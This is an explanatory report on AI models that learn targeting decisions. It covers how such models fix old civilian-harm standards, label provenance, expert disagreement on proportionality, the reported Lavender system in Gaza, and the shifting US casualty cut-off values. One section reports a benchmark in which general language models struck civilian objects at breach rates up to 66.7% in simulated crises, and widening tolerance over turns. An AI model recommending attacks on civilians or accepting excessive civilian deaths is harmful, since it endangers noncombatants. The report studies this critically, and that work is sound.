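# Is a learned model of targeting decisions still right? Changing civilian-harm standards, adapting enemies and new battlefields

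## What a learned targeting model keeps from past decisions, and how it goes out of date

A learned targeting model is a computer program fitted to past human decisions about whom or what to attack, or to past human identifications of people and objects. A military then uses it to propose, score or approve targets. Such models usually run inside larger software systems, called decision support systems, that gather intelligence and lay out options for a commander. The best known of these systems is the US military's Maven. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch, and it now merges satellite images, sensor data and reports on enemy troops, and suggests how to strike what it finds. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) put Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender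 in the same broad family, but warn that the systems differ a good deal.

A learned targeting model is trained on decisions from a particular war, made under the civilian-harm rules of the time and against an enemy with particular habits. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. Whether the model can still be trusted then depends on which part of a targeting decision it copied and whose decisions it copied.

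### From a sighting to an approved strike

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) sets out the six phases of targeting in US and NATO doctrine. Suppose drone footage shows lorries calling at a warehouse every night. The commander has already set an objective, such as cutting the enemy's supply of shells. In target development, analysts gather evidence about what the warehouse is for and open a file on it. Intelligence agencies vet the file by checking the evidence, and the command validates the target by asking whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the objective. Planners then compare weapons, the commander decides and assigns a unit, the unit strikes, and analysts assess the result for the next round. The US manual requires some entry on collateral damage (the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property) before vetting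 can start, as Popular Science reported in *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*.

The warehouse is a planned target. If the lorries turn up unannounced and a drone crew must decide whether to hit them on the road, doctrine calls it dynamic targeting. The two differ mainly in the time available. According to former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), planning a US air strike takes 72 hours by doctrine, and human reviewers check a listed target again in the last day or two before the strike. A moving target raises the same questions, with far less time to answer them, and Albergotti reports that the US military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets like these.

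Three legal duties apply. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, so the commander must determine whether the warehouse holds shells. The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for instance by striking at night when the workers have gone home. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions puts it. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available before the strike, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the decision was wrong.

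None of the three comes with a number. There is no single answer even to how sure one must be that the warehouse is military. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that treating "certain enough" as one fixed threshold does not match how militaries actually target. The numbers come from staff procedures. Planners estimate civilian harm with software that combines the weapon's effects, the type of building and the likely density of people nearby. Some forces have then compared the estimate with a casualty cut-off value, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. The cut-off determines who may approve the strike, and a strike on either side of it can be lawful or disproportionate.

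The law holds commanders responsible for a targeting decision and its consequences, but Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found no explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI. A model can therefore identify targets, estimate harm, rank targets or draft the approval, and "a human made the decision" will still be true in each case.

### Why militaries want them

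Speed and scale are the usual reasons for using AI in targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licences. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Newsmax cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day three weeks later. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

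A less obvious advantage of a fixed model is that it gives the same output for the same input. Two staffs with the same file may disagree, and a tired staff may decide differently than it would when rested. The model's consistency is useful if the output is right, but a wrong output means the same error recurs in every similar case.

Software needs definite quantities, and Vestner points out that using AI in targeting means converting qualitative judgments into quantitative ones. For distinction, one can at least begin to list features, but nobody has managed the conversion for proportionality, because civilian lives and military advantage share no unit. Learning from examples seems to avoid the problem, since a program can look for whatever regularity connects a few thousand files that experienced commanders approved or refused. Vestner expects AI to make the law of targeting more objective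 over time. But if the quantities come from old decisions, they fix the practice of those commanders at that time, which may have been better or worse than the law required.

### Fitting a model to labelled cases

Models are commonly trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect past cases, each with an input *x* (an image, a record of someone's movements, a target file) and a label *l*, which in a learned targeting model is a past human decision or identification. The program computes an output f(*x*) using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which give poor answers at the start of training. For each case, the software measures the error between the output and the label with a penalty called the loss, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over all the cases many times.

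If the labels are yes or no, a well-fitted model ends up close to

f(x) ≈ P_old(L = 1 | X = x),

the proportion of past cases resembling *x* in which people answered yes. An output of 0.8 on a target file would mean that the commanders in the training data approved about eight in ten files like it. Someone must still choose the score at which the system puts a target forward, and that choice is separate from anything in the training.

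To test the model, engineers usually hold back a random part of the data, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes, and measure how often the model matches the labels in it. The held-back cases come from the same war and the same decision-makers as the training data, so a score of 95% means that the model agreed with those people 95% of the time. If they habitually mistook a kind of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, repeating the mistake raises the model's score. The test uses ground truth, meaning what later proved to be the case, only where somebody established it.

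### Four kinds of model, and where the value judgment sits

Object recognition comes closest to pure fact. Maven's early models marked vehicles and people in video, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that they were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Vestner's examples include software that picks out tanks and a pod on the French Rafale fighter that recognises targets automatically. Someone could check the label "tank" by walking up to the vehicle. Such a label can still lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Shabibi writes, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim, and the Pentagon never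 released the results of a later review. On this account, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, but the judgment that the vehicle was a threat did not come from the detector.

Models that score people are harder to classify as learning facts or judgments. A typical one would take in phone contacts, movements and associations, with a list of known fighters as its labels, and return a score for how closely a new person resembles those on the list. Journalists have described Lavender in roughly these terms. The list itself depends on people's judgments about whether an armed group's cooks and policemen count as members, and how much evidence is enough to add a name. Setting the score above which a person becomes a target is also a value judgment, because lowering it means accepting more mistaken deaths in order to hit more fighters.

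A model that estimates civilian harm predicts a quantity, such as how many people will be in a building at a given hour, which an investigator could in principle check afterwards. Choosing what to count is a value judgment: the count could include only deaths, deaths and injuries, or also the people who lose their water supply when a pumping station stops working. The estimate cannot include a judgment about whether the harm is excessive, but if the same model is trained on whether commanders *approved* the strike, every label includes that judgment.

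General language models were not built for targeting, and they learn from a mix of sources. Maven has used Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Ranking targets by importance is a value judgment, and it can't be traced to a record of past targeting decisions because the model learned from general text and later human feedback. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of such models choosing targets in simulated conflicts, shows that some legal rules are easier to measure than others. Its Civilian Target Rate counts strikes on purely civilian targets, and any value above zero signals a conflict with the rule of distinction. Its Dual-use Target Ratio counts strikes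 on infrastructure that serves both civilians and the military. A high ratio shows only how often someone would have had to weigh proportionality, not that the law was breached.

One way to try to avoid the value judgment is to collect factual labels and apply a rule afterwards, such as "if the person carries a rifle and stands at a fighting position, then he is a lawful target." *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of shortcut on 2,000 items in each of four lower-stakes settings (clothing under a dress code, school meals, dogs in a block of flats, comments in a forum). One group of participants said whether certain features were present, and the researchers then applied the rule. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

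Labeling facts and judging violations directly gave different results. The share of people finding a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by about 20 for meals and dogs. Among the most disputed meals, 63% received significantly different verdicts under the two methods. Participants were less willing to say that a feature was present when that answer would decide whether there was a violation. Telling the fact-finding group what the judgment was for did not remove the gap, and models trained on the factual labels found more violations than people did. The participants were online crowd workers, so the gap may differ in size or direction for intelligence officers. Still, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that "armed" and "not armed" labels can replace a commander's judgment of who may be attacked.

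### Three kinds of change

Let X be the inputs a model receives and Y the right answer for each, given the facts and the standard now in force. Together they have a distribution that splits into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X).

P(X) describes which cases turn up and how often. P(Y | X) describes which answer is right for a given case. Distribution shift is any difference between P(X, Y) in the training data and P(X, Y) in use. The label L can differ from the right answer Y. The model has copied P_old(L | X), and its users hope this still matches P(Y | X) on the cases that now arrive.

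A change of battlefield is a change in terrain, weather, sensors or civilian life. It mostly changes P(X), the distribution of inputs. For example, a snow-covered tank is still a tank, but a model trained on footage of vehicles on sand has seen few such images and may get them wrong. This kind of shift doesn't reduce the model's accuracy where the new cases resemble ones it already handled well.

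A change of battlefield can also alter what an input indicates. Suppose a detector flags 90% of military lorries and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. If half of all lorries are military, 90% of its flags are correct. Then the army withdraws and traders move in, so that only one lorry in twenty is military. Out of 1,000 lorries, the detector now flags 45 of the 50 military ones and 95 of the 950 civilian ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. A flagged lorry is now probably civilian, even though the lorries look the same and the detector's error rates haven't changed.

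A change of standard occurs when new rules or norms change which decision is right for the same facts. It alters P(Y | X), the probability of each decision given the facts, and can leave P(X), the distribution of the facts, unchanged. For example, suppose a model sorts strike proposals into routine ones and ones that must go to a higher command, and was trained when the casualty cut-off value was ten. Of 1,000 proposals, 600 carry an estimate of zero to two civilian deaths, 250 an estimate of three to ten, and 150 more than ten. The model has learned the old practice perfectly and marks 850 as routine. If the cut-off then drops to two and the mix of proposals stays the same, the model gets 250 of them, a quarter, wrong. It still scores 100% on held-back cases from before the change. A frozen standard is the rule that the training labels imply and that the model keeps applying after people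 have changed it. Better images or more data from the old period would only make the model reproduce that rule more exactly.

Enemy adaptation is a shift caused by an opponent changing its behaviour, often in response to how the other side picks targets. It can change both P(X) and P(Y | X). Camouflage changes P(X). Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, which is one maker's estimate but a plausible one. Moving ammunition in bakery vans changes P(Y | X), because a bakery van becomes more likely to be carrying ammunition. Using the model contributes to the shift. If strikes follow whatever the model flags, an attentive enemy stops producing those signs, and the better the model worked at first, the stronger the reason to change. Civilians may also adapt, by avoiding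 roads or travelling in groups, and so no longer resemble the civilians in the training data.

Colijn and Podar, whose paper argues against autonomous weapons, call a change in the situation "data drift" and use "model drift" for a wider class that includes both changed legal definitions and changed military uniforms. Grouping these two is reasonable in the notation above, since both can alter P(Y | X), but they need different responses. New uniforms require new pictures, and a prisoner or a captured depot can establish which side wears which uniform. A new legal definition requires someone with authority to review the old labels.

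### Old record, misreading model, frozen standard

Public argument about a bad strike tends to confuse three failures that can all lead to a missile hitting the same building. The simplest is a stale record, such as a database entry that still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic. Even a flawless model that took this entry as input would return "barracks". The strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 seems to be an example, judging by the unnamed sources that Military Times and Albergotti cite.

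A model can also misclassify a building when its database is current. If a clinic puts up a generator and a mast, which in the training data stood almost only on command posts, the model may score it as a command post. Someone who visits the building or watches it for long enough can show that the score is wrong.

In the remaining case, the facts are right but the rule is out of date. Suppose the building is a command post and the estimate of six civilians in the flat upstairs is accurate. The model recommends approval because commanders approved such strikes two years ago, but the force has since lowered the level of civilian harm its officers may accept. Examining the building more closely won't reveal the error, and a reviewer who doesn't know the rule has changed can't catch it.

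One failure can also lead to another. When engineers take their labels from an old target database, each stale record becomes a wrong label, and the model can repeat the mistake on buildings that were never in the database. Correcting the clinic's entry protects the clinic but does not change the model.

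## Finding out whose judgments the model learned

A learned targeting model reproduces the judgments in its training labels, so an assessor's first job is to trace those labels back to the people who made them. Some of this will be in the model's paperwork. For the rest, the assessor has to ask the engineers who built the model and the staff who kept the target files:

- Who made each label? It may have been a commander, a junior analyst or a contractor, or engineers may have copied it from an old database.
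- What did the label mean to that person? "Approved" could mean lawful, or it could mean lawful and worth a bomb.
- Did the person decide before the strike or after it?
- Which rules applied on that date, including who counted as a target and what the casualty cut-off value was?
- What could the person see that the model can't, such as live video?
- Did several people judge the same files separately, and how often did they agree?
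- What happened to proposals that someone refused, or that nobody sent up?
- Who sets the score at which the system puts a target forward, and has anyone changed it since the last test?

Without answers to most of these, a high test score shows only that the model agrees with some unknown people.

The timing of a label matters because knowing how a strike ended may change how people judge it, even though the law requires them to disregard the outcome. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested experimentally whether laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience are susceptible to bias in such judgments. A training set that combines approvals given before strikes with verdicts from later investigations mixes judgments made without knowledge of the outcome with judgments that may have been influenced by it.

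Agreement is harder to establish, because an ordinary archive holds one decision per file. Someone has to give the same files to several people and compare the answers (and the same officer may answer differently a month later). The raw percentage can also flatter. Suppose two officers each approve 90% of files and agree on 85% of them. Two people approving at random at that rate would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, p_e, from the observed agreement, p_o:

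κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0, so these officers share very little beyond a habit of saying yes.

### How far experts agree about civilian deaths

An experiment on proportionality gives some idea of how much disagreement to expect. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested 289 academics from 11 countries who had written on the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens (*Unreliable protection*, European Journal of International Law, 2020). The detailed figures below come from a Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

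Each participant read about two attacks in an enemy country, one on the army's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The researchers told them that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who said yes could then answer that the attack was allowed only if it endangered no civilians, even with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths that they filled in. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied three details that ought not to matter: the order of the two attacks, whether the attack lay in the past or the future, and whether the question mentioned a figure of 30 deaths.

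The experts did well on the abstract part. About 97% of officers and 91% of academics called the headquarters a legitimate target, against 74% of the public. Most experts gave a number, while the public split fairly evenly between "none", "almost any" and a number. Experts also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires. But the numbers themselves were far apart. These are the answers of the people who gave one:

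| Acceptable civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Headquarters, mean | 2,027 | 11,448 | 53,393 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |
| Air base, mean | 527 | 30,888 | 90,259 |

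For the headquarters, even the middle half of the academics gave answers that differed by a factor of ten. Statman and colleagues found that lawyers did not differ much from philosophers or historians, and that officers with combat experience did not differ much from those without it. But they found large and consistent differences between Americans and non-Americans in how closely people agreed with one another, both among the academics (about half of them American) and among the officers (53% American, the rest Israeli). Israeli officers also accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. An assessor therefore learns more from knowing which army the officers who made the labels served in than from knowing that they were experienced. The year matters too, because this experiment predates the war in Gaza that began in October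 2023, and Israeli officers might not have given the same answers afterwards.

Some of the spread may come from how the question is put. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), summing up a wider project that also covered constitutional law, concludes that ideology, the order of cases and any number people have just seen all affect expert proportionality judgments. If the same is true when officers review target files, their labels partly reflect what they had just read.

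*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. That seems right for the middle of the range. There was more agreement at the upper end, where about three quarters of the people in each group who gave a number for the air base put it at 100 or lower. A model trained on such answers could plausibly learn to object to 1,000 deaths at a small air base, but the answers would give it no consistent judgment about 60. Real staffs may agree more than people filling in a questionnaire, because they have legal advisers, written cut-offs and colleagues to argue with, but that needs to be checked.

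### What a model does with disagreement

When engineers train a model to predict a number, the loss they choose determines which kind of average it learns. A loss based on squared errors pulls the output towards the mean. The officers' mean for the headquarters is 11,448 deaths because of a handful of enormous answers, although three quarters of the officers who gave a number said 200 or fewer. Their mean for the small air base is almost three times as high. A loss based on absolute errors pulls the output towards the median, which is 50 for both targets. Individual officers tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters, but the first model would predict more for the air base and the second would predict no difference.

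Disagreement between staffs is harder to spot when the labels are yes or no. Suppose a training set combines files from two staffs. One refuses any strike with an estimate above 5 civilian deaths, the other refuses any above 50, and each applies its limit consistently. If they contribute equally many files and the model can't tell them apart, it will score every proposal between 6 and 50 deaths at about 0.5. A user would probably read that score as doubt about the facts and might ask for another drone pass, but more footage won't help because the staffs disagree about the rule.

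If the second staff instead supplies 70% of the files, the score in that range rises to 0.7, and a system that puts forward everything above 0.5 now applies the second staff's rule to everyone. This happens because that staff filed more records, without anyone having chosen its rule. In wartime the busier staff may well be the more permissive one, since a staff that refuses fewer strikes has more approvals to record.

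The assessor should ask for the labels with the unit and date of each. Engineers can then fit or test the model separately for each staff and period, and show users where the staffs disagree. If the engineers discarded the unit and date before training, the assessor can measure the disagreement behind the model's single score only by having several people judge the same files in a new exercise.

### Lavender

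The fullest public account of faulty labels in a targeting system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with its sister outlet Local Call into a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The military disputes much of it. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so agreement between those two outlets is not independent confirmation.

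According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers gave it information about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software found characteristics those people shared. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. A book by an officer whom +972 identifies as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of signs that someone may be a militant include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

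One source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. A civil defence worker's calling pattern resembles that of many other civilians, so labelling him an operative also raises the scores of people who were never in the data. Other sources told +972 that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

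The score at which a person became a target also changed. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors to produce more. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but he said the count depended on how broadly one defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, he said, the machine began to list civil defence staff and police.

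About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence personnel checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. Even if the reported figure is correct, it leaves many questions unanswered.

The sample came only from people the system had picked, so 90% is the share of its choices that the checkers accepted. It doesn't show how many militants the system missed. "Affiliation with Hamas" is also a wider category than membership of its military wing. If 20 of the 90 people confirmed in every hundred were policemen or clerks, only 70 in every hundred were members of the wing. +972 uses both meanings, since it later describes the remaining 10% as people who were not in the military wing. The checkers were also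 intelligence staff, probably working from much the same kind of information as the model, so they would have confirmed its error wherever they shared its mistaken assumption about a phone's owner. Sampling error matters less than these problems, because with 300 people in the sample it would move the result by only three or four points either way.

The reported 10% error rate is also specific to the threshold in force when the sample was taken. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80 and 90% of them are operatives. Lowering the threshold to 60 adds another 10,000 people, 60% of whom are operatives. The list is now 75% correct, and the number of wrongly listed people has risen from 1,000 to 5,000. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point infers from the 10% rate that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. That is a reasonable warning,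 but multiplying 10% by 37,000 assumes that the sample's error rate still held when the list was at its longest.

B., who reviewed the output, said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army set a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where it had previously allowed none. B. recalled the limit dropping to five after a week and then rising again. Approvals from that month would reflect at least two standards, and no one could separate them in a training set that recorded only the month.

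The IDF, the Israeli military, rejects this account in a statement to the Guardian. It says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It says the journalists are describing a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the statement, military directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The IDF says its procedures also require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes where the harm would be excessive. It "outright rejects" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. A spokesperson told +972 that the tools are auxiliary and help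 officers in the process of incriminating a target, and denied that a kill list existed.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that parts of the two accounts can both be true, because the military describes what its directives require while the officers describe what they did at five in the morning with hundreds of names waiting. The IDF says its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. The officers say that before the war the army allowed only senior commanders to be bombed at home, and that this changed after 7 October. A legal rule covering all members of an armed group could have stayed the same while the army changed which of them it chose to hunt.

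The disagreement over prediction is sharper, because a database that cross-references sources does not rate people by their resemblance to known militants. Besides what its sources said, +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by the commander of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to lists of known militants, and said that his side set the threshold. He was talking about the fighting of May 2021. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the military never had such a tool, but it doesn't show how anyone used one in late 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

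Even if the IDF's account is accurate, someone should ask who put each name in the database and what definition they used. In its own statement, the IDF lists members of an organised armed group and people directly taking part in hostilities as lawful targets. That list does not include affiliation with Hamas, which is what the reported sample measured.

### The strikes that nobody approved

Even if every label in the archive is careful and its author is known, the archive can mislead because somebody chose which cases went into it. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. In the textbook example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant commits another crime only if the judge releases him, so the data include no outcomes for the people judges kept in jail. In targeting, an army can find out who was in a building it hit, though counts of the dead are often unreliable. If the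 commander refused the strike, usually nobody checks who was inside.

Suppose commanders receive 1,000 proposals and approve 600, and 540 of the 600 approved buildings, or 90%, turn out to be military. Anywhere from none to all of the 400 refused buildings could also have been military, so the rate for all 1,000 lies between 54% and 94%. If a model learns from the 600 and then scores proposals that no commander has screened, its real success rate could be anywhere in that range. Let Y be whether a building is military, X the information in its file, and A = 1 an approved proposal. The archive gives P(Y | X, A = 1), but the user needs P(Y | X). The two match only if the commanders refused for reasons that the file records or that had nothing to do with whether the building was military. A commander may have refused, with very good reason, because he saw children's washing on the roof in a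 live video, and the file may not mention it.

The same gap affects a model that copies the decisions themselves. If the archive holds only approvals, engineers have to find their "no" cases elsewhere, perhaps by drawing buildings at random. The model then learns to tell a command post from an ordinary house, but its training data lacks the doubtful cases that people argued over and turned down, which are the ones where a commander would most want help.

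The refusals that do survive in the archive may be misleading. +972's sources said the army would not strike a junior militant who lived in a high-rise because it did not want to spend an expensive precision bomb on him, whereas in a building of a few floors it could use an unguided one. An engineer looking at the archive could mistake this pattern for concern for the residents of tall buildings. A model that learned it would seem cautious, although the refusals had more to do with the price of a bomb than with the people inside. The file's estimates of expected harm can also be rough. Just Security describes Israeli officers estimating a building's occupants by assuming that they had left at the same rate as the neighbourhood's phones.

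Lists of known fighters have a similar gap. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and that this was why the army wanted such a machine. If the training list came mostly from people Israel already watched, the model had to recognise junior fighters using examples that were mostly of other people.

An assessor should ask for the refused proposals and the reason for each. If two commanders received similar files and one refused far more often, the additional strikes the other approved give some idea of what the stricter one was refusing. This works only if files were assigned by chance, and staffs often send hard cases to particular people. Otherwise, the assessor can have analysts investigate a random sample of refused sites from scratch, though this takes time that a force at war may say it doesn't have.

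### When there are no labels to inspect

A general language model has no archive of targeting decisions to trace, so the only way to find its standard is to test it. Fine-tuned military versions are a partial exception, because one can ask who wrote the examples used for the extra training. Scale AI, an American data company, made one such version, Defense Llama, by adapting Meta's Llama 3 for military planning.

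*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* is an example of such testing. Three general models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted for nations in a simulated crisis and chose actions over several turns. The study ran 90 simulations across three regions of the world to see whether location changed the models' behaviour. Besides the two measures of target type described earlier, it used a simulated version of the casualty cut-off value to show how many civilian deaths each model would accept.

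All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times as many as Gemini 2.5, which averaged 0.90. The average simulated casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. A buyer choosing between these models would therefore also be choosing a tolerance for civilian deaths, which the purchase contract would probably not mention.

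Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm as the exchange went on, or the crisis may have worsened and the later targets may have been worth more, which could justify more harm under the same standard. Averages over an escalating scenario can't separate these explanations. Testing long sessions as well as single questions would help an assessor, because a model that looks restrained in its first answer may not look restrained in its tenth.

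The study doesn't claim that its scenarios have correct answers, or that its results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The three models are also old by now, so the figures should not be applied to the systems militaries use today. The method can still be used, and it would be more informative alongside a simpler test borrowed from Statman and colleagues. The assessor would describe one target, keep every other fact the same, and raise the expected civilian deaths from zero to several hundred until the model's recommendation changes. That point is the cut-off the model is in effect applying. The assessor would then repeat the test with a less valuable target, again with the order reversed, and again with an irrelevant number in the text. These repeats show whether the model responds to military value, as it should, and whether its cut-off stays the same when nothing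 relevant has changed. The assessor would have to run the whole series again for each new version of the model and each change to its standing instructions.

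## Checking whether the civilian-harm standard has moved

An approval from 2016 is useful to a model's users today only if the rule behind it still holds. Both the 2016 rule and the current one can be hard to establish. Armies usually classify their casualty cut-off values, so the public record consists mostly of leaks and interviews. These don't always agree, but they show that the values have gone up as well as down, sometimes within a single campaign.

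### The American cut-off values

Defense Daily traces the cut-off numbers to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. A drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car in Kandahar, and an American general wanted to fire. A military lawyer in Florida stopped him because nobody could prove who the four people around Omar were. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who ran the drone cell that day, said that US Central Command (the headquarters responsible for the war) held a conference some months later to set cut-offs in advance. A commander whose estimate fell below the cut-off could tell the lawyers to stand down. On this account, the military invented the cut-off partly to let commanders shoot, although people now discuss it mainly as a restraint.

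The later values are only partly known. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* draws on documents WikiLeaks released for the early years in Iraq. A 2016 Military Times report on the bombing of ISIS cites current and former officials who remembered different figures.

| Campaign | Reported cut-off value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, after the 2003 invasion | 30 | BuzzFeed News, Defense Daily |
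| Iraq, from 2007 | up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Iraq, later | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, around 2010 | as low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, early ISIS campaign | 0 | BuzzFeed News, Defense Daily |
| Iraq and Syria, by 2016 | 5 in Iraq | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |
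| All operations, from 2018 | none | Defense Daily |

Some of the disagreement may come from faulty memory, but much of it probably comes from treating the cut-off as one number. Gersten said the cut-off was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Military Times describes permissions that covered an area as small as a city block and lasted a few hours. Special forces and the wider coalition could also work under different cut-offs in the same country. An approved strike with an estimate of eight civilian deaths may therefore have been routine in one street and exceptional in the next, and an assessor can't tell which without knowing the cut-off that applied to that strike.

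The written value could also differ from what commanders did. Gersten recalled phoning General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 14 or 15 civilians, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". A model fitted to which strikes went ahead would learn that 15 was acceptable. Training it instead on which strikes needed a phone call would teach it the lower, written value from the same archive.

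The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, disagreed. He said there was strong evidence that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians, and that having a number forces commanders to think about people they never meet. A model trained on files from before the change may still sort proposals around a boundary of five or ten, even though no current document contains that limit. The assessor has no new number to compare with the old one and has to work out the present standard from recent decisions.

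### The 2022 action plan and its reversal

In August 2022 the Pentagon published a civilian-harm action plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The plan called for more thorough planning before an attack, including better information on where civilians were. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction that made civilian-harm mitigation standing policy. An assessor who read only these documents would conclude that the American standard had tightened.

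The changes that followed left much less of a written record. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives. That month the Army secretary and the acting head of policy each proposed major changes to the programme. By April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision. The military nevertheless ended funding for the programme's data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. An official at one command said the command had largely shed its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the plan's term ended.

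The 2023 instruction was still in force when the inspector general reported, and federal law still requires the Pentagon to have such a policy. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with the instruction. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, a senior House Democrat told the Army's leadership that it was breaking the law. An official cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* said the administration wanted to close the programme's research and training centre but needed Congress to change the law first.

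By the start of the Iran war in February 2026, the Pentagon's civilian protection programme had about two dozen people left, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. In April the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restarting it with 70 people. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the United States sent no delegation when the international group it had founded with the Netherlands met at NATO headquarters. No decision to restore the programme appears to have become public by early October 2026.

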